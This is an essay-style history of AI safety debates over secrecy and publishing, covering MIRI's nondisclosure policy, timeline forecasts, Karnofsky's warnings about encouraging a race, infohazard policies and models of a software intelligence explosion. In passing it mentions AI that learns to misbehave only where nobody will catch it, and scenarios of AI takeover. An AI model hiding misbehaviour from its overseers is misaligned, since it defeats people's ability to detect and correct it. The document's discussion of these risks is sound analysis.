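Bensinger (2018) posted a link on LessWrong under the title *On MIRI's new research directions*. The readers who replied mostly sympathised, but several saw disadvantages for people outside MIRI. Donald Hobson pointed out that the people who eventually make the breakthroughs may not be researchers yet. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its current work, partly to learn the subject and partly to find out whether they are any good at it. A commenter called TurnTrout was planning a doctoral dissertation on how to limit an AI system's impact, and did not look forward to rediscovering things MIRI already knew.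 John Maxwell thought this kind of duplication might be useful. NASA sometimes has three teams write the same program separately, because the three versions are unlikely all to contain the same bug, but it can let the versions vote only because it has all three.

Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a field of alignment research, but sensible for an organisation that had decided to do something else. David Manheim said it resembled a problem in biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent the things they fear in case they give somebody ideas. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, because readers notice what the experts are afraid of. Soares had a slightly different worry, which was that a reader might use MIRI's results.

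A commenter called rk asked whether researchers could share some work cautiously and publish other work openly. Perhaps AGI needs deep new insights, as people at MIRI tended to think, and researchers should be cautious about sharing those. Or perhaps engineers will reach AGI by extending existing methods, a possibility that Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, took seriously. Research on making those methods safe could be public, since it might not help anyone pursuing the deep insights.

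Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019 after an internship with Christiano at OpenAI. He and MIRI agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception to its policy of withholding research by default, and he announced that his research would remain public by default. He was working on how to make sure that an AI system trained by Christiano's methods adopts the goals its trainers intend. Hubinger believed that progress depended on collaborating with other safety researchers and the wider machine learning community, and that he could not do this without sharing his work. He said he would still review his results for possible harms before publishing them.

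One reader of Hubinger's announcement understood the rule as a way to relieve pressure on researchers. On this reading, if everyone on a project thought it should obviously be public, it should be made public without any bureaucracy.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

A member of the LessWrong team congratulated Hubinger on staying public and repeated advice given to a friend about taking jobs that involve secrets. The advice was that the wrong job may leave you unable to tell people the true reasons for your beliefs, and may make public discussion no longer worth the trouble. Technical secrets can therefore keep people quiet about opinions that no policy covers, such as when they expect AGI.

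Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had objected to this kind of silence in a July 2019 LessWrong post called "The AI Timelines Scam". She described conversations in which people feared that DeepMind or China would soon develop AGI and concluded that they had to develop it first. They added that they must discuss strategy in private so that others would not get the wrong ideas. Taylor thought these claims rested mostly on scary stories.

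The commenter Vaniver, who worked for MIRI and helped run LessWrong but was speaking for himself, replied that explaining why timelines are short could shorten them. If someone announces that they expect short timelines because technologies X and Y might fit together well, somebody else may combine them. He thought it had been sensible for scientists to be secretive about whether nuclear weapons were possible, for much the same reason.

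Vaniver's example shows that it can be hard to separate a view about timelines from a technical insight. Predicting human-level AI by 2029 doesn't help anyone build it, but giving the real reason for that date might. He admitted that secrecy has a drawback even here, because someone who tells nobody about the idea of combining X and Y won't find out if others have already tried it and found that it doesn't work. He therefore wanted people to discuss such ideas privately rather than not at all.

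Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, accepted that X and Y could be a problem but thought it was easy to avoid. He suggested that researchers publish the probabilities they assign to different dates and say how much of their reasoning they are withholding. For example, a researcher might say that 60% of it rests on technical views they won't share and 40% on base rates and similar evidence, which they will. Readers would then know what the researcher believes and roughly what kind of reasons they have.

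He listed four drawbacks of keeping quiet. If nobody examines safety researchers' reasoning about timelines, they are more likely to be wrong and may do less relevant work as a result. They waste effort because everyone has to rederive the same arguments and figure out whom to trust. They find it harder to coordinate because they lack common knowledge, where everybody knows what everybody else knows. They also lose credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers.

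The possibility of error is also a reason to publish. If a theory of how AI will reach human level is probably wrong, publishing it does little harm, because a reader who acts on it will probably get nowhere. Ngo thought most such theories would be wrong because predicting the future is very hard, and he doubted that safety researchers could foresee AI's path any better than thoughtful machine learning researchers. Vaniver mostly agreed with his analysis and singled out this point.

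The argument that a published idea may be wrong is a good reply to the worry about recipes, since a mistaken recipe is not much use, but it doesn't work for attention hazards. If a respected researcher announces that AGI is five years away and a defence ministry responds with a crash programme, the programme exists even if the researcher was wrong.

Ngo then asked Vaniver to imagine the same debate two decades earlier, about whether to publicise recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff. Ngo argued that the potential harm would have been very similar, because the ideas might have led researchers to build self-improving AI sooner. Ngo still thought that publishing them had been "clearly the right decision", and asked whether Vaniver agreed that the situations were analogous. Vaniver replied without discussing the comparison.

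"Clearly" seems too strong. Ngo did not try to estimate how much harm the publicity had done, and if it brought DeepMind and OpenAI forward by a few years, the harm was large. Nor was there really a decision to make two decades earlier, because Good had published the idea in 1965. In Ngo's favor, without the publicity there might have been very few AI safety researchers in 2019, and they would have had much less to argue about. His analogy fits some forecasts better than others. The general idea that AI might improve AI is much less specific than a claim that X and Y fit together, so even if publishing the general idea was a success, that is weak evidence for publishing the specific one.

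By this stage, Vaniver and Ngo were both more willing to publish a bare forecast than a blueprint. They still disagreed about how often a view about timelines depends on something as specific as X and Y. Neither could settle this in public, because whoever had the best examples should not share them.

Other people in the thread ran into the same difficulty. One participant argued that secrecy may be right for technical details but is wrong for strategy. In this participant's view, anyone who wants people interested in AI strategy to have better beliefs about it should talk to them, because people with bad beliefs are the ones who do stupid things.

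Another participant replied by describing an imaginary researcher, Alice, who has correctly realised that a topic is dangerous. She can't share what she knows, and she can't explain why without revealing it. If everybody assumes that people with secrets are hiding something disreputable, Alice has to choose between spreading dangerous knowledge and damaging her reputation. That pressure might also affect what she chooses to research.

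Alice has other options, as her critics pointed out. She could argue from historical or hypothetical cases. She could also share the information with Carol, whom both she and the sceptical Bob trust, and Carol could tell Bob how dangerous it is without revealing it. This last proposal is sensible and would presumably work for a single secret among people who know one another, but it is harder to see who could fill Carol's role for the general public.

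The case for privacy also included a commenter's story about the Space Shuttle, told to show that rivals can work out technical details from a strategy. The United States claimed that the Shuttle would save money, which it obviously would not. Soviet planners trusted the Americans to be rational, inferred that the Shuttle had a secret use, and built their own version to be ready. But there was no secret use, and the Soviets copied the Shuttle because the public explanation for it made no sense. Outsiders may draw the same kind of inference if AI researchers start to act as if AGI were close while refusing to discuss when they expect it. The story may therefore be a better argument for giving believable reasons than for giving none.

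Keeping forecasts private can also make people sound more alarmed than they are. Vaniver noted that a sensible person would see a doctor about a 5% chance of Lyme disease. Similarly, someone may think AGI within ten years is fairly unlikely but spend nearly all their time preparing for it because that case is urgent. Colleagues then describe them as having "short timelines", and anyone who hears that description without a probability may conclude that the experts expect AGI within ten years.

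### A draft in a shared folder

The most influential forecast of the period was a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, released in September 2020. Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion and wanted to know when "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system. Then she estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the draft puts the chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

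Cotra asked readers not to spread the key graphics, but she announced the report on LessWrong and linked to a Google Drive folder that anyone could open. She included the quantitative model, written in Python, and the research organisation Ought helped her connect it to a forecasting platform so that readers could compare other people's estimates of its inputs. Someone also copied the announcement to the Effective Altruism Forum, with a note that Cotra might not see the comments there.

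She objected to "low-bandwidth" sharing, which circulates the conclusion without the argument. She had written most of the report before July and had not yet dealt with all the feedback she had received since, so the numbers were still in flux. She did not mention any fear that the forecast would encourage people to build AI faster, and the reasons she gave are enough to explain the request. She also shared the model, which she probably would not have done if she had feared that the information itself was hazardous.

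Cotra's draft on biological anchors circulated among colleagues before it became public. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that David Roodman reviewed it in April 2020, five months before Cotra posted it. His review later went into a public folder with the other reviews. Academics routinely share drafts this way, and it isn't usually considered secrecy.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, noted in its own guide that the report ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices and was "still just a draft!" Even so, Yudkowsky wrote a very long essay rejecting its method and saying that AI would come sooner, and others wrote long replies. Astral Codex Ten notes that he offered few numbers of his own, though he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky had been saying since at least 2013 that he did not know which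 decade it would be, so he probably offered few numbers because he was uncertain, not because he was cautious about hazards.

### The missing chapter

A year later, Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research organisation, used Cotra's estimates of falling computing costs in a history of the future, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He had begun it at a workshop for writing such stories. He tried to write down the most plausible sequence of events he could think of, in detail and with dates. He wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He thought most stories about the future go wrong because the author chooses the ending first.

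In his story, companies build enormous models in 2022 and 2023, and the hype becomes "insane". By 2025 they have lost interest in making models bigger. Instead, they have them run for longer before answering, in groups of cooperating parts that he called bureaucracies. In 2026 AI assistants finally work. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, which have learned to discuss their own feelings in whatever way users like best. AI-written propaganda has helped divide the internet into separate ideological territories.

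Many of Kokotajlo's predictions came true. Collier (2026) went through them with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called them "frighteningly accurate". His emphasis on running models for longer was especially good for a forecast written in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He was wrong about propaganda and about how soon the chip shortage would ease. He also expected companies to make capable agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier he felt he had been lucky to get the exact years right. His record matters for the risk of drawing attention to an idea, because people are more likely to act on a forecast if the forecaster has been right before.

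But the story stops at the end of 2026, before AI begins to do AI research on any scale. It contains no intelligence explosion, although Kokotajlo had said he would keep writing until he reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." He said he was posting the first five years to get feedback that would help him with the rest, but the rest never appeared.

He has since explained this several times. In a comment under *What 2026 looks like*, written after the release of ChatGPT, he said he had a draft of 2027 in which AI takeoff begins and AI systems take over. He found the takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about, wanted to get the earlier years online first, and never finished the draft. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he "basically chickened out" and deleted the last chapter, because research was beginning to automate itself in the story and there was too much uncertainty.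 He used the same phrase when introducing AI 2027, the scenario in which he and his co-authors eventually wrote the ending, in a passage that Manuel reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Whenever he gives a reason for having "chickened out", it is that the chapter was hard to write. Nothing he has said suggests that he was afraid of what readers might do. His post quotes Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, who had a similar difficulty. Shlegeris wanted somebody to write a trajectory giving world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion, but said he did not know how to write even one unless takeoff was ridiculously fast.

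In the same comment, Kokotajlo said he wanted it on the record that the story ended with AI takeover in 2027 and a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He asked readers to work out which abilities AI would still need to speed up AI research, and to tell him if they found an obstacle he had missed. This openness suggests that he had not deleted the chapter to avoid giving developers ideas.

He spoke up because many readers who thought AGI was at least twenty years away had agreed with the story without noticing that, if its events happened, something far more drastic would be about to follow. Kokotajlo had left out the intelligence explosion because he could not write it well enough, but the effect on these readers was much the same as if he had hidden it. The story did not alarm them, and presumably it did not tempt them either.

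While working at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote one scenario that stayed private. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that it made him realise that once one company pulls ahead in an intelligence explosion, its rivals will suddenly have an interest in demanding regulation. He did not tell her why it stayed private. The reason may have been its contents, or just that he worked for OpenAI.

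He gave Sun a more mundane explanation for why so few such forecasts exist. He guessed that dozens of people could have written *What 2026 looks like* as accurately as he did, but they were busy building AI at OpenAI or Anthropic, or trying to make it safe. Writing it took him about two months at half-time. People who don't write their forecasts down also avoid having their mistakes pointed out five years later.

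## 2022 to 2024: public warnings, and the fear of encouraging a race

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months. MIRI (2024) credited ChatGPT's success with starting much of the public conversation about AI risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Soon afterwards the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

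All this made it easier to justify a public warning. AI was already widely discussed, so one more article would probably do less harm than it would have in 2018. It might also do more good, because lawmakers had started to listen. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a 2023 forum on AI by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

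But people mostly learned from ChatGPT that AI was useful, and they could know that without ever having considered that AI might take over AI research. ChatGPT also brought in many investors and officials who were new to the subject. The audience for AI was becoming large and unsophisticated, which is when Lewis and colleagues had warned that publicity is most risky.

### Half a warning

In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained how a well-meant warning about AI can lead people to join the race to build it. The warning has to convince people that AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes, and that building it in a hurry could be disastrous. People won't worry about haste unless they already believe AI could be that powerful, so the warning starts there. But this is also the easier part to understand, and it may be the only part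 they accept. If so, they decide that people or countries they like must build powerful AI first, and try to help them do it as fast as possible.

Karnofsky distinguished between two ways of thinking about AI. In the *competition frame*, the question is whether the right or the wrong people will build powerful AI first. In the *caution frame*, the worry is that a hurried race could leave everyone worse off, either because AI develops dangerous goals of its own or because people rush to grab power and lock in their own values. The two frames often lead to opposite recommendations. Someone using the competition frame may want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, and may want to speed up laboratories whose leaders seem wise. Someone using the caution frame would rather that governments and investors stopped investing so heavily in AI, and that the major powers learned to trust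 each other. Karnofsky saw merit in both but expected people to overrate competition by default. Altman's 2015 email is an example of the competition frame, since he concluded that someone other than Google should build powerful AI first.

Karnofsky said he had seen something like the story of the friend happen in several significant cases, but shouldn't give specifics. He worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security. He thought they were obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and comparatively uninterested in dangers that threaten every country.

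He named two kinds of message that he would rather people didn't spread on their own:

- AI is hugely important and may arrive soon.
- AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how, or with an emphasis on the risks that are easiest to understand.

Warning that AI is dangerous can have the same effect as saying it is powerful, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful". People who understand the danger poorly may also relax too early. If a company trains its AI until the worrying incidents stop, they may conclude that the problem is solved, even if the AI has only learned to misbehave where nobody will catch it. Karnofsky compared this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he was unusually good at hiding his own.

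Karnofsky preferred to tell people that AI could turn on whoever builds it, since there would then be no advantage in building it first. He also wanted people to hear that developers should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. He hoped communicators would explain these points in enough detail for listeners to defend them in an argument, and he recommended repeated conversations with people they knew rather than "viral blasts".

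Karnofsky gave about half a dozen messages he wanted people to spread, each under its own heading. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum still complained that it was unclear what the messages were, and could find only two: relate AI to Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films, and remember that AI that looks safe might not be. If a reader on a sympathetic forum can miss most of the messages, a busy official probably will too.

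Karnofsky had published a message of the first kind himself. His series of essays "The Most Important Century" argued that advanced AI could dramatically speed up science and technology, and so make this the most important century ever for humanity. In a footnote, he explained why he had gone ahead. He thought "AI could be a huge deal, and soon" was more or less a prerequisite for understanding the rest of the subject. He wanted to make the idea clearer and more credible to a number of people, and he wanted critics to tell him what he had got wrong. But he was nervous about encouraging a race, so he took some precautions:

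- He put the word "century" in the title because he expected such a long time frame to be less exciting to the people who worried him most.
- He raised the danger of misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive. He also wrote at length about the problems of overemphasising competition.
- He ended the series with an essay against being too eager to act.
- He accepted invitations to podcasts but did not seek them, as he thought people who came to him would treat the subject more carefully.

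He did not claim to have got all the tradeoffs right. The precautions were sensible and took him little effort, but nobody measured whether they worked. Most of them also reach only people who read the essays. Someone who hears a one-sentence summary will hear the part about powerful AI, but the title is the only precaution likely to reach them.

Karnofsky rejected the argument that efforts to raise awareness had so far done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI. He thought that a world without those efforts might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but would be worse overall because it would have almost no awareness of the risks and almost no community working on them. His own organisation kept publishing, and Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds came out the same year.

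Karnofsky suggested, though he was not at all sure, that people describe in realistic detail what the world might look like after an AI-driven explosion in science and technology. He hoped the strangeness of such a world would put readers off rushing towards it, and said the idea of living in the most important century made him somewhat want to vomit. Nielsen worried that a detailed story might serve as a recipe.

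### MIRI asks governments to stop

MIRI's change of direction was more drastic. In December 2020 Soares had written that the research push behind the secrecy policy had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing up its views. Yudkowsky then turned to the public, giving an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023 and writing an article for *TIME* in March. The article called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by international agreement, and was the magazine's most visited page for a week. He also gave a TED talk.

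Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but the public and policymakers had responded to the arguments better than it expected. Policy and communications would therefore probably take priority over research. Bourgon thought policy efforts were also very unlikely to save us, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

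GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, had also alarmed some of MIRI's staff, who now found it more plausible that AGI would need few or no further algorithmic advances. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

Stewart (2024) reported in the *April 2024 Newsletter* that Soares had become MIRI's president and that the communications team was growing. The team had two people at the start of the year.

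Gretta Duleba, who managed that team, set out its approach in May 2024. MIRI's one objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She replied that plenty of organisations were already doing this, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened their views in public. She also thought many people had known about the risk for years and either kept silent or discussed it only with other insiders. She asked them to reconsider and talk to their friends and families.

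MIRI's message fits Karnofsky's standards well. Duleba wanted policymakers to understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children, in which case the winner of a race would gain nothing. But listeners might accept only part of the message. A defence official might doubt that AI will kill everyone and still remember that some clever people expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful.

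MIRI also wanted to reach some of the people Karnofsky feared most. Duleba hoped to persuade policy advisers who think carefully about risk, "particularly those with experience in national security". Karnofsky thought such people tended to see AI as a race, but Duleba thought some of them were unusually well equipped to recognise the risk of catastrophe. They could both be right about different officials, and neither offered more than an impression. Duleba acknowledged that it was hard to measure how well MIRI's channels worked, and asked readers to send in stories of what happened when people came across its material.

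Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, said in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement that she disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was still MIRI's advantage in the medium to long term. She wrote that scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the laboratories needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also expected influencing the laboratories to achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

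### What survived from 2018

In 2018 MIRI had left outreach to others because it thought its comparative advantage was in research. It later abandoned this approach completely. MIRI was still in a hurry, but that no longer justified sparing researchers the work of explaining themselves, because its plan now depended on explaining. Soares's wish to protect half-formed thoughts from a wide audience may still have made sense, but there was less research to protect. In 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team told a forum user called Roko that it did "much less" alignment research than before.

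Soares continued to worry that safety research might help others build more capable AI. In spring 2023, while still running MIRI, he wrote a post called *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. Soares admired their work but asked them to keep private any understanding that could significantly advance AI's capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would stunt its growth. But he expected that if researchers ever learned enough to matter, they would stumble across major improvements in capabilities before their work saved anyone.

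He proposed a network of researchers at different organisations who would share their findings freely and promise not to use them to advance frontier capabilities. He also said that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the people openly working on capabilities, long before approaching interpretability researchers.

In 2018 he conceded that a new theory of alignment would be less dangerous to publish if AGI was near. That concession does not apply to interpretability, which studies the networks that companies already have, so a company could try out a useful finding the following week.

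Neither Bourgon's announcement nor Duleba's strategy mentions the old policy, even to repeal it, defend it or apologise for it. Bourgon recounts MIRI's history and describes 2017 to 2020 as a period of "engineering-heavy" alignment research, but does not say that MIRI kept most of the results private.

Researchers could warn the public without disclosing research results, as Yudkowsky did when he told the readers of *TIME* that AI was likely to kill them. MIRI reversed its priorities in 2023, but there is little sign that it changed its mind about keeping technical results secret. Duleba's appeal to insiders who had kept silent was a bigger break with the past, though she was criticising a habit of silence, not the policy of withholding technical results.

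### The case for saying less

Others thought that safety researchers were still saying too much. The most detailed attempt to turn this worry into rules is the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a safety start-up led by Connor Leahy. Some of Conjecture's staff had struggled to handle hazardous ideas at EleutherAI, an open-source group whose discussions were public. The policy covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, but not information that would merely embarrass the company.

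Conjecture classifies each project as secret, private or public. Staff may discuss a secret project only with named individuals, and a private one only with named groups. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret. Staff should talk about secret projects rather than write about them where possible, and ideally shouldn't know how many there are, though Leahy can see everything. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior manager, loses their job. Before a private project can become public, all its members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve.

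Conjecture justified this strictness by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If people leak independently and each has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that 30 people all keep it is only 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 74%. The calculation is also a problem for Soares's network, since 100 members who are each 99% reliable would have only a 37% chance of keeping a secret.

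Some of the policy's examples of dangerous information are attention hazards. One reader asked what to do when convincing a friend that timelines are short requires discussing capabilities. Vaniver had run into the same problem in 2019.

In May 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, asked people on LessWrong to stop publishing almost all ideas about AI. Leake argued that alignment researchers have to succeed before somebody builds a superintelligence that isn't aligned, so people should publish an idea only if doing so helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Leake thought it almost never does, because many more people work on capabilities, they have more money, and it is easier to build any superintelligence than to build an aligned one. The argument applies even to minor ideas, since a small push in the wrong direction still does some harm. Leake also objected to calling ideas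 frightening, because that tells people which ones are powerful.

Leake also had a good answer to the objection that an idea is already public. Publicity is a matter of degree, so there is still a reason not to spread a widely known idea even slightly further. Hardly anyone gives the right amount of attention to the ideas that would help them most, so a reminder can make a difference. Bostrom had made a similar point about salience. It seems to apply even more to essays about the intelligence explosion than to technical papers, because a paper may contain something new, while another essay on self-improving AI mostly draws attention to a known idea.

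Leake still welcomed posts that helped people think more clearly or that might persuade capabilities researchers to stop. But alignment researchers who needed to share their work privately had no infrastructure for doing so, and Leake had no solution. Leake suggested that they keep their ideas to themselves, and that anyone who found this difficult stop thinking about AI and get into a video game instead.

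### Who loses more from secrecy

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to this argument with a rough calculation. He estimated that at least ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups were equally talented, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities research by less than 10%. Publishing safety work should speed it up much less. He compared this with a case in which not publishing halved the pace of safety research.

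This is a strong reply because it works on Leake's own terms. If alignment is 20 years away and superintelligence is 10, silence that halves the speed of alignment research would put alignment 40 years away, but would delay superintelligence to 11 years at most. The gap would grow from 10 years to about 29. Silence would keep the gap at 10 years only if it slowed alignment by about 5%, and even this assumes that publishing safety work helps capabilities as much as working on capabilities directly would.

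The calculation assumes that safety research has no special power to advance capabilities. Another commenter objected that it sometimes does, and gave the example of training models on human feedback, which helped OpenAI turn its odd text predictors into a widely useful product. Greenblatt doubted that this example supported the objection. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that research that makes AI more helpful in the short term also makes it more profitable and so attracts investment, an effect that a count of researchers leaves out.

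The fullest case against secrecy came from Beren (2023), a researcher who had worked at Conjecture. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, he wrote that he had started out convinced of the need for secrecy but changed his mind after seeing it in practice. His main complaint is that secrecy prevents feedback. People who think they have had a dangerous idea don't test it, and often don't search the literature, since they are not going to pursue it. Many times, somebody eventually told him a "super infohazardous" idea, and he found that it had been public for years and had never worked very well. Even an idea that seems missing from the literature may be one that several PhD students have already tried without success, because failures are hard to publish.

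Secrecy can also inflate reputations, because someone who claims to have a dangerous idea seems both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check. Beren argues that secret ideas are always overrated because skeptics cannot challenge them. He adds that leaders can cite secret reasons to avoid questions about their decisions, or use secrecy rules against whistleblowers.

Beren thinks rules against sharing ideas would hurt safety research more than capabilities research, because only safety researchers would obey them. Capabilities researchers are more numerous, get quicker feedback from experiments and have no qualms about sharing their work. Safety researchers would have to do without one another's ideas, and newcomers would have nothing to read. He argues that if only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to know about later advances in machine learning, most of the people who made those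 advances would never have entered the field.

MIRI is a possible example. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that in some research areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or why it failed. This is a real drawback, since others may now be repeating its mistakes, but it doesn't show that MIRI would have succeeded if it had been open. Beren's evidence is also limited to his own observations, and he does not identify the ideas or the people, so readers can't tell how typical they were.

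Beren argued that people should call an idea hazardous only if they had strong evidence that it met four conditions. It must advance capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It must also work on real systems at scale, not already be reasonably well known, and have no use for safety.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, thought this was too lax. If AGI requires a new approach, early pieces of that approach won't work at scale, just as rocket fuel does nothing for an aeroplane. The danger also depends on who is speaking, because people might listen to a leader in the field who names the next approach in a keynote speech, but not to a random person who guesses it correctly. The tests would also clear every forecast of an intelligence explosion ever written, because a forecast can't be run on a computer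 and so can't work at scale, however many people it encourages to start building.

Byrnes preferred to decide case by case whether to publish, and found it stressful because he never learned whether he had decided correctly. When he had an idea that seemed important if true, he often waited. Someone else would eventually publish the idea if it was right, and he could then discuss it freely, while little was lost by keeping quiet if it was wrong. Waiting is sensible for a technical insight, but it works less well for a warning, because a government needs to hear a warning in time to act on it.

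## 2023 to 2026: mathematical models of AI speeding up AI research are published

In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted someone to turn the rival views of an intelligence explosion into growth curves and check them against history. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, announced a draft report that came close to doing this. He posted the announcement on 23 January, about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Karnofsky, who helped run the organisation Davidson worked for, published his worries about encouraging a race that month.

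### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power that goes into a system with the quality of its algorithms. A new algorithm that gets the same result from half the chips doubles the effective compute of the existing chips. He first estimated how much more effective compute developers would need to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that could do 20% of them. Then he estimated how quickly they would cross that gap.

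Developers can cross the gap by spending more on training, getting more computing power for each dollar, or finding better algorithms. AI can help with all three, which creates the feedback. A system that can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work can presumably help design chips and algorithms, and it also gives companies a reason to spend more. So developers should cross the later part of the gap in less time than its size suggests.

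According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected the whole transition to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year after that. People had been calling this kind of forecast a "slow takeoff" because it has AI improving continuously, without sudden leaps. The blog compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much lower than the one next to it.

Davidson's report was easy to find and experiment with, whereas Cotra had asked her readers not to spread her graphs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where visitors could enter their own assumptions and graph the results. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, hosted a talk on the draft that March and posted the recording, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

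### Software alone

By 2025 Davidson was writing for Forethought and had narrowed his question to whether AI progress could accelerate even if nobody made any more chips, just because AI systems kept writing better software. If so, it could happen inside one company, without the new factories and power stations that might alert everyone else. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Daniel Eth imagined AI systems that handle the whole process of developing AI, from choosing a research question to testing the result. They concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

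The equation behind this comes from the economics of innovation. Call the level of software *A*, so that if *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work. The usual assumption is that *A* grows at a percentage rate of

k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *k* sets the units. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less, because researchers get in one another's way, so doubling their number may less than double their output. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder after researchers have found the easy ideas.

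While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, *L* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Put *A* in place of *L*, fold the fixed number of chips into *k*, and the growth rate becomes

k × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, progress slows down. Modellers often write this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

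If λ is 1 and *r* is 1.2, β is about 0.83 and the exponent λ − β is about 0.17. Doubling *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or about 1.12, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If *r* is 0.8 instead, β is 1.25 and the exponent is −0.25. Doubling *A* then reduces the growth rate to about 84% of what it was, so each doubling takes about 19% more time than the last.

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes two months, all ten take just over a year when *r* is 1.2, twenty months when it is 1, and a little over four years when it is 0.8. When *r* is 1.2, *A* becomes infinite in the equation after about 18 months, which economists call a "singularity".

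Four years is still fast, since the same gain would need more than six at the tripling per year that Cunningham and colleagues take as the recent rate. A loop that is slowing down can therefore be very disruptive if it starts quickly enough, and one that is speeding up can bring only a modest gain if it soon hits a limit. So in their 2025 paper on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* along with the initial speed-up from automating the research, the distance to the limits of software, and how much is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel. With *r* at 1.2 and only three doublings left, the explosion in the example above ends in its sixth month with software eight times as good.

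### Guessing at r

Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the extra effort must have been just enough to cancel the extra difficulty. In the equation, this means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Epoch AI calls this the conventional way to tell whether the loop will explode.

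Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, so algorithms triple in efficiency. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because staff numbers at the leading companies have been growing two- or threefold a year and the supply of chips a little over threefold. Since the two growth rates are equal, *r* is 1, which is on the boundary.

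Other researchers have reached very different figures for the improvement in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list the ones below. Dividing the logarithms gives the value of *r* that each figure would imply if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
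| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.1 |

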